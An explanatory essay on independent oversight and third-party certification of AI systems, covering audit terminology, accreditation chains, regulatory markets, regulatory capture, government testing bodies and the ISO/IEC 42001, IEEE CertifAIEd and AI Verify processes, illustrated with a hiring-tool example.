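# Independent oversight and third-party certification of AI: who checks, who pays, and who answers for the result

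## What certification is and who takes part in it

In third-party certification, an organisation that neither made a product nor means to use it checks the product against a list of requirements and, if the product meets them, says so in writing. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies, defines certification similarly, as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Food companies and makers of electrical goods have bought such certificates for decades. AI developers have begun to buy them too, and governments have begun to decide which certifiers they will trust and what legal effect a certificate should have. This raises the awkward question of who answers for the harm when a system certified by a government-approved body goes wrong.

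AI assurance, a loose term for any work that measures and communicates whether an AI system deserves trust, is a young trade. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market and valued it at about £1 billion in 2024. Firms that check other companies' systems made up only a small part of that market.

### Checks by the developer, the customer and a third party

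Suppose company A makes a tool that ranks job applicants, and employer B uses it to decide whom to interview. A's own engineers can test the tool before release. B can test it before buying, perhaps on last year's applications. Certifier C, which gains nothing from selling or using the tool, can also examine it. ISO/IEC 17000, the field's standard vocabulary, calls these first-party, second-party and third-party checks (ISO, 2020).

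If A hires a consultancy and controls its work, the check is still first-party, even though the consultants aren't on A's staff. So is a check by A's investors. A regulator that enforces consumer protection law counts as a second party, because ISO groups it with the organisations that represent users. A government laboratory that tests A's tool on the public's behalf is therefore not strictly doing third-party assessment, though most people would call it independent.

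ISO also separates independence (freedom from someone else's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). C can be independent of A, which neither owns it nor gives it orders, and still lack impartiality because it would like A's business again next year. Independence comes in degrees. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, looks at how much control the developer keeps over which systems the assessor sees, which questions it may ask and what it may publish. At the most independent end, nobody limits the inquiry or the wording of the findings. A certifier working under contract to A, on a scope that A has agreed, probably belongs in the middle.

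### Evaluation, audit, verification and certification

Bogen complains that people in AI use words such as audit, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, and so expect different things from the same exercise. Company A's tool illustrates the differences.

An evaluation produces a finding, usually from tests. C might feed the tool ten thousand invented applications and discover that it places women four ranks below men with the same qualifications. This finding is not yet a verdict, because nobody has said how large a gap is acceptable. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise explain that testing in general supplies evidence for a formal statement that something meets requirements, but is not itself that statement.

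In an audit, the auditor gathers information and judges how far the subject meets requirements set beforehand. ISO explains that without requirements, the auditor would not know what information to collect. An auditor of A might spend most of the time on records and interviews and hardly examine the tool. The audit ends in a report, which can be mixed or damning.

Verification means checking whether a claim is true, such as an announcement by A that it tested the tool on 50,000 past applications and found no gap between men and women. ISO uses the word for claims about things that have already happened, and uses "validation" for claims about an intended future use, which can only be confirmed as plausible. (This sense is unrelated to "government validation", discussed below.) Recent US laws and bills use "verification" more loosely, giving the name "independent verification organisation"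 to a government-approved assessor whose work may go well beyond checking claims.

Any of this can end with someone reviewing the evidence, deciding that the tool meets the requirements and issuing a statement that it does. ISO calls the statement a declaration when A issues it about its own tool and a certification when C issues it. The review *AI Certification* found "self-certification" to be one of the field's main forms, but the term contradicts ISO's definitions.

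An evaluation that finds problems can still be a good evaluation, and outsiders may get to read it, but a certificate is issued only if the tool passes. If C examines A's tool and refuses to certify it, the public may be unable to tell whether A was refused or never applied.

### The chain from A to E

Accreditor D examines C and approves it as a certifier, and State E recognises the result. B may see the names or logos of C, D and E together on A's website and conclude that all three have looked at the tool, when only C has.

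A vouches for its own product in whatever terms it chooses. B makes no claims about the tool, but only B controls how its managers use the rankings, and no certificate issued to A covers that use.

C vouches that the tool met stated requirements, but only for the exact version, use and setting that C examined. If A retrains the model in March, or B starts using it to choose whom to lay off, C's finding does not cover the change. The requirements may also leave out the risk that matters. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose maker wants to show that it is electrically safe, but the standard used to test it covers the cord and not the heating element. Similarly, a certificate for the security of A's applicant data would not show whether the tool ranks applicants fairly. C does not promise compensation either. In ISO's wording, the assurance "does not, of itself, provide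 contractual or other legal guarantees".

An accreditor vouches for a certifier. The full definition of accreditation, reproduced in ANSI's (the American National Standards Institute's) *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*, covers a certifier's competence, impartiality and consistent operation in specific activities. It does not extend to the products the certifier has passed. Britain's national accreditor is UKAS, and the UK government's *The National Accreditation Logo and Symbols* (2024) forbids anyone to use the accreditation symbol in a way that suggests UKAS or the minister has approved a product. It also forbids any suggestion that UKAS accepts responsibility for the work of the certifiers it accredits. Canada's accreditor likewise bars the use of its symbol to imply that it has approved a product (SCC, 2024).

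Carnahan and Phelps note that the accreditors that assess certifiers declare their own compliance with the standard for accreditors and also assess one another. Accreditation is not compulsory, as ISO points out, and a certifier without it may still be reputable.

Job applicants have no role in this chain, although the tool can lead to their rejection. They chose none of the organisations involved and may never learn that a certificate exists.

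### What "government validation" can mean

State E can do two quite different things, and public debate tends to run them together.

E can approve the certifier, which is usually called designation. The 2004 edition of ISO's vocabulary defines designation as government authorisation of a body to carry out specified assessments (the entry is reproduced by PTB, Germany's national metrology institute). By designating C, the state says that C is fit to judge tools like A's, but it has not looked at A's tool itself. The European Union's "notified bodies" are certifiers that a member state has designated.

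E can also accept the certificate, which means the state treats C's finding about this particular tool as settling, for example, that A may sell the tool or that B has met a legal duty to check it.

In telecoms equipment trade, one government designates certifiers and another recognises them. NIST designates accredited American certifiers and laboratories to foreign regulators. The foreign regulator formally recognises them, then accepts their results within the scope of that recognition and under its own rules. Similarly, in New Zealand, the government-appointed body IANZ designates local assessors, the government notifies the importing country, and regulators in that country accept the results. The designating government does not examine the equipment itself.

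A state could license C but give C's certificates no legal effect, which would make the licence roughly a recommendation. It could also pass a law accepting certificates from any accredited certifier without examining C itself, and so rely entirely on D. A state can also endorse only D. The UK government, for example, appointed UKAS by regulation in 2009 and licenses it to use symbols bearing the Royal Crown, which accredited certifiers and their customers may then display under conditions. A purchaser who sees a crown beside a certificate could understandably think the state had approved more than it has.

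After a failure, the state faces different criticism for each of the two acts. If E approved C, critics will ask whether E checked C properly and kept watching it. If E accepted the certificate, they will ask why E relied on a private finding instead of doing its own inspection.

### Procedures, products and people

A certificate can cover how an organisation works, what it makes, or what an individual can do. Most of the confusion is between the first two.

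Workday sells human-resources software, so its position is roughly that of company A. In a press release, Workday (2025) announced "two highly respected third party accreditations" for its AI governance programme. One of them concerned ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. By the definitions above, Workday had not gained an accreditation, because it is not a certifier. According to a separate Workday announcement, a firm called Schellman certified the programme to ISO/IEC 42001, and another firm, Coalfire, evaluated Workday's AI processes against NIST's voluntary risk framework. Dayforce, a competitor, described its own two results as "independent validations".

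The certificate covered a programme of governance, which matters more than the wrong noun. Accreditors and standard-setters have tried for years to stop people reading such certificates as verdicts on products. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* deals with the best-known standard for quality management. (The IAF was the international association of accreditors; a successor, Global ACI, has taken over its role.) The document says customers may expect a certified company to know which laws apply to its products, monitor product characteristics and correct faults when they appear. Customers should not conclude that the product itself is certified, or that it is better than a rival's. For food safety management, IAF and ISO add that certified companies may still have to recall products, and that the certifier has not verified full compliance with the law.

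A management certificate for A would mean that A has a procedure for finding bias, staff responsible for it and records of their work. The tool could still be biased. For example, A may have found the gap between men and women, logged it correctly and scheduled a fix for the autumn. The certificate is still worth something, because a company without such a procedure would probably not have found the gap. But B needs to know which kind of certificate it is looking at, and the paperwork does not always make that clear. Workday's compliance page, for instance, lists the products to which its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies, and a hurried buyer could mistake the list for a set of product approvals.

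To issue a product certificate, C would have to examine the tool itself. Carnahan and Phelps describe product certification as designed mainly for mass-produced goods, where the concern is whether later units match the one the certifier tested. Software raises a different concern, because A can change every customer's copy overnight.

Certifying a person means confirming that they have the skills for a job, and in AI that person is usually the assessor. Britain has focused on this kind of certification. The UK government compared certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods that assurance firms use and accrediting the firms. It judged certifying professionals the most promising in the near term, because the market was too immature for the other two options, and it left the certification of AI products out of scope. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) describes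 professionalisation more broadly, saying it can also include codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a consortium launched in June 2026 will spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information assessors need from clients. Certificates for professionals would come later, probably starting with auditors.

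That order has some precedent in other fields. For *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the CDEI, a UK government unit, interviewed experts in fields from aerospace to medical devices and found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment. Still, even a well-qualified auditor at C provides no evidence about A's tool until they have examined it.

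### The four jobs of an oversight body

An oversight body, in the broad sense, is any organisation with a standing task of keeping AI in check. It may set the requirements, assess systems against them, supervise the assessors, or investigate when something goes wrong. Existing institutions mostly divide these jobs among themselves. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. ANAB, a large American accreditor, supervises certifiers but, according to ANSI, does not sell certificates itself.

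Investigation is the job most easily left unassigned. ISO asks anyone with a complaint about a false claim of certification to take it first to the certifier concerned. If that fails, ISO offers to help the parties talk, but it does not guarantee a resolution or accept any liability. This process may be adequate for a misused logo, but it would be a poor way to find out why A's tool had been rejecting qualified women for a year.

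The case for keeping the jobs apart is that whoever does one can catch mistakes made in the others. If C wrote the requirements, it would be tempted to write ones it could check cheaply. If D also sold certificates, it would be judging its competitors. And if C investigated the failure of a tool it had certified, it might have to admit that it had missed the problem. This last combination looks the most dangerous, because bad requirements and lax supervision often come to light only through an honest account of what went wrong.

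Complete separation of the four jobs is rare, however, and not obviously desirable. Under ISO's definitions, a certifier may own the scheme it certifies under. In the United States, as Carnahan and Phelps describe, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires certain workplace products to meet safety requirements, and recognises and audits the private laboratories that assess them. The Federal Communications Commission lets private bodies certify radio transmitters, but requires them to re-examine samples of what they have certified and to report to it every year. Each agency does two of the four jobs and leaves routine assessment to others. The Department of Agriculture, by contrast, inspects meat and poultry itself.

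Dividing certification among four bodies also has drawbacks. The people who assess systems are often the first to learn that a requirement is unworkable, but if another body wrote it, they can only ask for a change. After a failure, each body may also be able to show, truthfully, that the fault lay just outside its remit.

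## The case for oversight bodies outside government, and the case against

A government could check AI systems with its own staff, as the US Department of Agriculture does with meat. Supporters of using bodies outside government usually make four arguments: buyers cannot judge AI systems; developers should not judge their own; public agencies lack the staff, pay and speed; and a private body is better protected from changes of government. The first two arguments show only that the checker should be independent, and a state laboratory might serve as well as a private one. The case for going outside government therefore depends on the last two, for which the evidence is more mixed.

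### Why anyone independent should check

An employer choosing between two hiring tools cannot see which maker took more care to avoid bias, so it will not pay extra for that care, and makers have less reason to spend money on it. A certificate that the employer trusts would let a careful maker charge for the effort.

This argument works only if someone competent has vetted certifier C, because B may be no better at judging certifiers than at judging tools. It also covers only the qualities B wants to buy. Applicants don't buy the tool, and B may be content with a cheap one that treats them unfairly, so long as nobody notices. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give the example of policing software, whose makers naturally put the police who use it ahead of the residents who live with the results. Demand from buyers will not protect those residents. It can justify a voluntary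 certificate, but a legal duty to undergo assessment must be justified by harm to people outside the sale.

The argument against self-assessment is that developers profit from releasing their products and people tend to go easy on work they profit from, so somebody else should check it. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Companies can also silence employees who find problems. Raji and colleagues describe how Google dismissed members of its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and how Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

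So a developer should not be the final judge of its own product, though its tests may still be useful because its engineers know the system best. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) accept that internal testing is sometimes enough, even though they work for evaluation organisations.

Raji and colleagues also point out that academics, journalists and campaigners have uncovered some of the most striking cases of algorithmic bias, including some that state testers missed. NIST tested face recognition software for years without comparing its errors across demographic groups, so it overlooked that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST did not make this comparison until the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group,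 published its own audit, Gender Shades.

But these outsiders work uninvited and have no contract with the companies they examine, unlike a licensed certifier, who works for a fee. Their record is therefore better evidence for protecting uninvited critics than for setting up government-approved certifiers. Such critics do need protection, and at the same 2024 workshop Raji listed the lack of safeguards against retaliation among the barriers auditors face.

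### Early proposals for independent oversight

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a broad scheme in *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (2016). Reviewers would examine the plans for a major system before it went into use, experts would monitor it in operation, and investigators would work out what had happened after a serious failure. He modeled the investigations on those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which looks into American plane crashes. The board is a federal agency, so "independent" here meant independent of the developer and the operator, not necessarily private.

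Falco and colleagues, in *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (2021), narrowed the idea to three things an auditor could check: an advance risk assessment, records of the system's operation, and compliance with the law where it runs. They saw audits as the practical substitute for broad ethical principles, which they thought were too costly to put into practice and enforce. The records may be the most valuable part, because without them nobody could reconstruct a year later why A's tool had turned down qualified women.

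Raji and colleagues then asked what makes audits work, and looked for answers in finance, health care and environmental protection. They concluded that much depends on the arrangements around the audit:

- who chooses the target and the scope
- how free the auditor is from the company
- what access and legal protection the auditor gets
- what professional standards apply
- what has to happen once the findings are in

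Critics doubt that audits alone will hold anyone to account. They see audits of companies' social and environmental conduct, which some enthusiasts propose as a model for AI, as a warning, because vague criteria let auditors approve almost anything.

### Whether governments can do the work themselves

Some argue that governments should delegate AI oversight to private bodies because those bodies have more capacity. In this view, overseeing AI takes people who understand it and rules that change about as fast as it does. Public agencies struggle to pay such people or to rewrite rules quickly, and private bodies can do both.

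Much evidence suggests that government oversight bodies are thinly staffed. New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). At the federal level, Raji and colleagues note that a 2022 bill on algorithmic accountability proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission because the agency lacked the capacity to audit.

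*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023; updated for publication in 2026) makes the fullest case for giving bodies outside government a role in setting rules. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies their scheme would cover. The paper describes a "technical deficit" in government. The EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework call on developers to identify and reduce risks, but do not specify how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. Governments hope that standards bodies will supply the detail, but ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company choose its own objectives.

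Their article also contains a good counterexample. Chinese authorities turned their 2023 rules on generative AI into a numerical standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The effect on the quality and cost of Chinese systems is still unknown, as Hadfield and Clark say, but a state can evidently write a precise test when it wants one. States can also find people to run tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Legislatures can raise budgets and lift salary caps, so the shortage looks more like the result of past choices than a permanent limit.

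Hadfield and Clark also think that even well-paid public engineers would lack the incentive to invent new tools of oversight, because governments are poor at taking financial risks. This point is harder to dismiss and may be right, though they give little support for it.

The political argument for a body outside government is that it will be steadier, because an agency's priorities, budget and leadership can change when presidents and ministers do. CAISI, for example, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it and was expected to turn it from safety towards acceleration, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. One director, Collin Burns, reportedly lost the job after four days. Yet the institute kept testing throughout, and in May 2026 it announced three new agreements with developers.

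Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to shield the body that approves certifiers from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. They cite ABET, the American nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees, as a precedent. Such a shield would block good ministers as well as bad ones, and voters could not redirect the body by electing a new government. Operating outside government also doesn't remove dependence on others. Kalkar and colleagues say independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few frontier companies, which can withdraw it faster than voters can change a government.

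### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark want to keep political choices with government while drawing on private expertise. They published the first version of their scheme, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model. It works in steps:

1. The government decides what result it wants, for example a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
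2. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, devise methods of achieving the result and apply for a licence.
3. Every company in the field has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one, and it can switch.
4. The government measures the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

A private regulator would have more power than certifier C. It could write detailed rules, require a continuous feed of data from its clients' systems and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines.

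The market is meant to draw money and talent into inventing better ways of checking AI. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but they are not supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, because their licences require all of them to achieve the result the government has set.

This only works if the government can measure that result. With cars it can count crashes. For frontier models, Hadfield and Clark's worked example is preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons, where the government cannot wait to count failures. They would instead have an expert group license red-teaming companies, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its work justified "high confidence" that attackers could not get the model to help them make such weapons, and the experts would decide what counted as high confidence. The government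 would then be relying on a panel's opinion of a method instead of measuring an outcome, and a licensed company that quietly tested a little less than its rivals might escape notice for years.

The case for private regulators also depends on how many companies there are to supervise. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. That would meaningfully reduce the government's work in a field like hiring software. But CAISI has agreements with just five frontier developers, and a state able to supervise five regulators could probably supervise five developers directly. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition among regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies made a given type of AI. Regulatory markets therefore look most promising for everyday applications with many suppliers and countable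 harms, and least promising for frontier models, the focus of most of the recent American laws and bills.

### The objection from democracy

How much bias or danger to accept is a political choice, and in a democracy, people who answer to voters should make political choices. Private certifiers do not answer to voters, so on this view they should not decide what counts as safe or fair.

Hadfield and Clark make much the same argument against leaving AI to standards bodies. Engineers in the nineteenth century could write standards for steam boilers without settling any political dispute because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people do not agree on what makes a hiring tool fair. The public also cannot easily follow the discussion. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 to read fourteen of ISO's AI standards, on condition that they did not share them.

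Their answer is that government should set the goals and private bodies should choose only the methods. Kalkar and colleagues similarly would not let independent verification organisations (IVOs) decide which risks call for regulation. But choosing a method often involves choosing a goal. C could check whether A's tool selects men and women at equal rates, or whether it is equally accurate for both, and the same tool can pass one check and fail the other. A legislature that bans unjustified discrimination and leaves the measure to C therefore lets C decide part of the policy. It could keep more control by specifying the measure, but would lose some of the flexibility that made delegation attractive.

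Supporters of private verification sometimes reply with opinion polls, but these do little to resolve the dispute. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVO laws, in which 67% of Americans viewed the idea positively. They also cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% favoured compulsory "independent safety standards" for AI developers even if development slowed. A respondent could want such standards and still prefer a public agency to do the checking.

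### Capture, like-minded experts and lenient competitors

Critics also fear capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. Private certifiers sell their services to developers, depend on them for information and hire from the same circles, and people in that position tend to adopt their clients' point of view. Payment by the assessed company is the most obvious cause of capture, but friendship and shared training may have as much influence.

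According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies. They warn of an ideological "monoculture", drawing on recent work by Bogen and two co-authors. An honest evaluator could then miss a danger because none of their peers worry about it. Kalkar and colleagues think this is already affecting what evaluators look for. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Risks on that scale may well deserve priority, but a biased hiring tool would fall far below the threshold, and developers have an interest in where it is set.

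Regulatory markets could worsen the problem of overseers and developers coming from the same pool of experts. Hadfield and Clark hope that engineers will leave AI companies to found private regulators, bringing their knowledge with them, but these engineers would also bring their outlook and their friendships. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, raises the question of whether most regulators would be such start-ups or existing institutions. Existing institutions might keep more distance from developers, but they would probably know less about the technology.

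Moving the work into government would not solve this problem. Hadfield and Clark point out that public regulators also face lobbying, share professional networks with industry and rely on it for information. CAISI recruits from the same small pool of people, and Burns had previously worked at Anthropic. Widening the evaluation teams would address the problem more directly. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to include specialists in the field where a system operates and, where relevant, people from the communities it affects. They also want proficiency tests and conflict-of-interest rules modelled on forensic science, where good intentions did not prevent bias.

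Competition among certifiers creates a further danger. If a company can choose its certifier, the certifier has a reason to be lenient, because a strict finding may send the company to a rival. Hadfield and Clark answer that the threat of losing a licence would deter this, and that rival certifiers would have an incentive to expose a cheat. The licence is the better safeguard, because rivals might just as easily match the leniency, and then none of them would want to call attention to it.

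Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private oversight can fail when the state does not supervise it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were largely protected from lawsuits over their errors. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had far too little money to oversee Boeing's checks on its own aircraft. Delegation may make oversight cheaper, but the government still needs its own experts and the will to revoke a licence. *Both eyes open* assumes a government strong enough to make every AI company use a regulator, which may be the hardest condition to meet in practice.

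### Testing by the state

CAISI is the best example of the alternative, testing by government. Its May 2026 agreements were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson told Axios that its 2024 arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing in updated form. CAISI's evaluators test models before and after release, and developers often give them versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that the evaluators can test dangerous abilities thoroughly. The agreements allow for testing in classified settings, and experts from across government may take part. A private certifier would struggle to match this. Developers might hesitate to give a model without safeguards to a firm that also works for their competitors, and a firm without security clearance could not check a model's answers against classified information about weapons.

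CAISI's role has limits, however. NIST describes product improvements resulting from its evaluations as voluntary. CAISI focuses on national security, so its evaluations would not help B choose a hiring tool. It is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. The public cannot judge a classified evaluation.

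The British government set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 because it believed governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems". But Hadfield and Clark observe that neither Britain nor the United States has required developers to use the government's evaluation tools. The government laboratories in both countries therefore depend on companies' cooperation, much as private evaluators do.

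A government oversight body may not get good information either. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data about an algorithmic system. The agency relied on an outside developer for such requests and failed to provide complete and credible data in time.

New York is combining public and private money to test frontier AI. On 10 November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced that the state would open a testing centre, according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026). Its researchers will examine, among other things, whether AI systems can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). The centre belongs to Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). In January, SUNY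 (2026) put the centre's funding at $30 million from private donors, led by the Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda, and $25 million from the state.

More than 80 scientists will contribute to New York's state AI testing programme, under leaders from Columbia University and Cornell Tech, according to Politico, quoted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). Hochul's office hopes they will scrutinise the safety frameworks that developers must submit under the RAISE Act. Private donors are paying for more than half of the programme, and academics will run it. This may get round the state's staffing problem, but voters did not choose the donors or the academics. Much will also depend on whether developers give the centre their unreleased models, as they do CAISI.

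### Which body should do which job

Elected governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, and should choose the metric when that choice determines the policy. State laboratories are well placed to test for weapons-related dangers, which requires secret information and models without safeguards. Private certifiers are better placed to do routine assessments of ordinary products, because there are many products and each needs testing in the setting where people use it. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey whose respondents rated private verifiers combined with other mechanisms at least as highly as private verifiers alone for catching real harms. The survey reports opinions rather than measured results, but it fits this division of labour.

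Academics, journalists and campaigners should remain free to look for problems that neither the state nor the certifier thought to test for, as they did with face recognition. After a serious failure, the investigator should probably be a public body that can compel evidence and had no part in approving the system or its certifier.

Kalkar and colleagues advise that whoever approves certifiers should not also carry out evaluations. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 would go against that advice by having CAISI, which already tests frontier models, license the private verifiers of those models. If CAISI and a licensed verifier both missed the same danger, CAISI would have to judge the verifier's failure while defending its own.

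## How an AI certification is carried out, step by step

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records an organisation uses to run its AI work. Company A, which makes the applicant-ranking tool, might well start with this standard, because its customers already know similar certificates for quality and information security. Accredited certifiers for the standard are still fairly new. BSI (2025), a large British certifier, announced in November 2025 that it was the first to gain accreditation for this work from UKAS, Britain's accreditor.

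### Applying and agreeing a scope

A begins by telling certifier C which offices, teams and AI systems it wants the certificate to cover. A can include the team behind the ranking tool and leave out the one building an interview chatbot, and the certificate would still be valid. C then works out how long the audit should take. ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for certifiers doing this work, has an annex for this step (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*).

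The company also has to audit itself before the certifier arrives, and it can ask for a trial run. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* suggests that clients consider a "gap analysis", in which the certifier points out weaknesses and the client corrects them before the official process starts. A company with a clean audit may therefore have had a trial run first.

### The two-stage audit

The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a guide from an industry group, describes a two-stage audit. Stage 1 covers the management system's documents and design. C's auditors would read A's AI policy, its risk and impact assessments, and its reasons for adopting some controls in the standard's annex and omitting others. They would check whether the system would meet the standard if everyone at A followed it.

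Stage 2 usually comes four to eight weeks later, according to CertPro's *ISO 42001 Audit*, and tests whether people at A follow it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework* puts the length of Stage 2 at one to three weeks, depending on the scope. If A's policy requires a bias test before every release, the auditors might pick the March release and ask for the test report, the name of whoever approved it and a record of what A did about any problem. They would not normally run the test themselves.

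If the March report is missing, the auditors record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement of the standard or of A's own procedures. If the report exists but shows women ranking four places below equally qualified men, and a manager has signed it to accept the gap as within A's limits, the auditors can question how A chose those limits. But the standard lets A set its own objectives, so the auditors may have no grounds to object.

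A has to address the nonconformities before C issues a certificate. ISO/IEC 17021, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, requires C to verify that A has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one C need only accept A's plan to correct it. It also requires someone who took no part in the audit to make the final decision. This reviewer works mainly from the file, so they may catch weak reasoning or leniency toward a client the auditors liked, but they are less likely to notice that the auditors never asked about a particular release.

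### Surveillance, renewal and withdrawal

The certificate lasts three years. C returns after twelve and twenty-four months for a surveillance audit, which is a shorter review. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, surveillance audits focus on how A operates, evaluates and improves its management system, and check only a sample of the controls. A full recertification audit follows. A control left out of both samples could go three years without outside review, during which A might release dozens of versions of the tool.

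C can also make a special visit between audits, for example to investigate a complaint. Clients must tell their certifier about changes that could affect the management system, such as a new owner or a wider range of activities. It is unclear whether a routine retraining of the ranking model would count as such a change.

If A seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses a surveillance audit, C should suspend the certificate. If A still does not fix the problem, C withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. Withdrawal ends A's right to advertise the certificate, but employer B can keep using the tool to rank applicants unless a law or contract prevents it.

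### What B can conclude from the certificate

B can conclude from the certificate that C judged A to have had a working management system that met the standard within the stated scope. Like other management certificates, it doesn't show whether the tool is accurate or fair, or whether B would have accepted the risks that A accepted.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the work of an international group of researchers and companies, traces this gap to AI management standards, whose early drafts concentrated on how organisations make and carry out decisions without making clear whether the aim was safety, efficiency or profit. The group still thought certification could usefully begin with the tools available, provided governments led in setting the objectives.

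Companies tend to claim more for their certificates than the audits show. In *Sapia.ai certified to ISO/IEC 42001*, the hiring-software company Sapia.ai calls its certificate "independent proof that every part of our AI" follows a framework of integrity, accountability and fairness. An auditor who samples records from a management system cannot vouch for every part of the AI, and the standard does not require them to.

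### A certificate for the product: IEEE CertifAIEd

IEEE, the engineers' professional association, offers a certificate for a particular product, service or system. Its CertifAIEd scheme has criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The process, as IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* sets it out, would run like this for A:

1. A and an IEEE-authorised assessor identify the product, describe how it works and agree the scope.
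2. Together they draw up a profile of the human values the tool affects and how strongly. The profile determines which criteria apply.
3. A gathers evidence that the tool meets each criterion. The assessor comments on the evidence, and A then writes a document called a "Case for Ethics".
4. A separate IEEE-authorised certifier reviews the document and related material, writes a report and, if satisfied, issues the certificate and adds A to a public registry.

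This examines the tool much more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does, since A must produce evidence about the product as well as its procedures. It also has the same useful separation between the person who assesses and the person who decides. Its weakness is that A supplies the evidence. If A tested the tool only on CVs from British graduates, the certifier would receive results only for them and would have to think to ask about everyone else. The assessor might have asked earlier, but has spent weeks helping A improve its case.

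In 2026 IEEE also offers a cheaper option. A single licensed assessor can carry out what IEEE calls a basic review. The company may then use an "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo and pay $499 a year to be listed in a registry. Upgrading to full certification costs a one-off $2,999. IEEE states that these assessments do not meet its requirements for certification, but B would have to know the scheme well to recognize the difference from a logo.

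IEEE listed about 300 authorised assessors for the scheme in July 2026, many of them in Malaysia, Dubai, Austria and Greece. The number reflects interest in the training more than demand for the certificate. The best-known customer is probably the City of Vienna, whose deputy director general says the city had its AI programme certified.

### Reports without a pass mark: AI Verify

Singapore has focused on testing and reporting. AI Verify began in 2022 as a project of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and now belongs to the agency's subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The *AI Verify Testing Framework*, which IMDA extended to generative AI in May 2025, has 106 process checks under eleven principles, including six checks under fairness. Each check lists something the company should do and the evidence that would show the company has done it, such as a written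 policy on what to tell consumers. A company can fill in the checklist itself or have an outside auditor validate it.

Software that accompanies the framework, the *AI Verify Testing Toolkit*, can also test a model for fairness, robustness and explainability, but only if the model uses traditional machine learning. A would need other methods if it had built its tool on a language model. A company that runs these tests on its own model is still doing first-party checking. X0PA, a real hiring company that shortlists candidates with a traditional model, told the foundation that it spent about two weeks learning the system and still uses it for fairness checks (AI Verify Foundation, *Minimising Biases in Hiring*).

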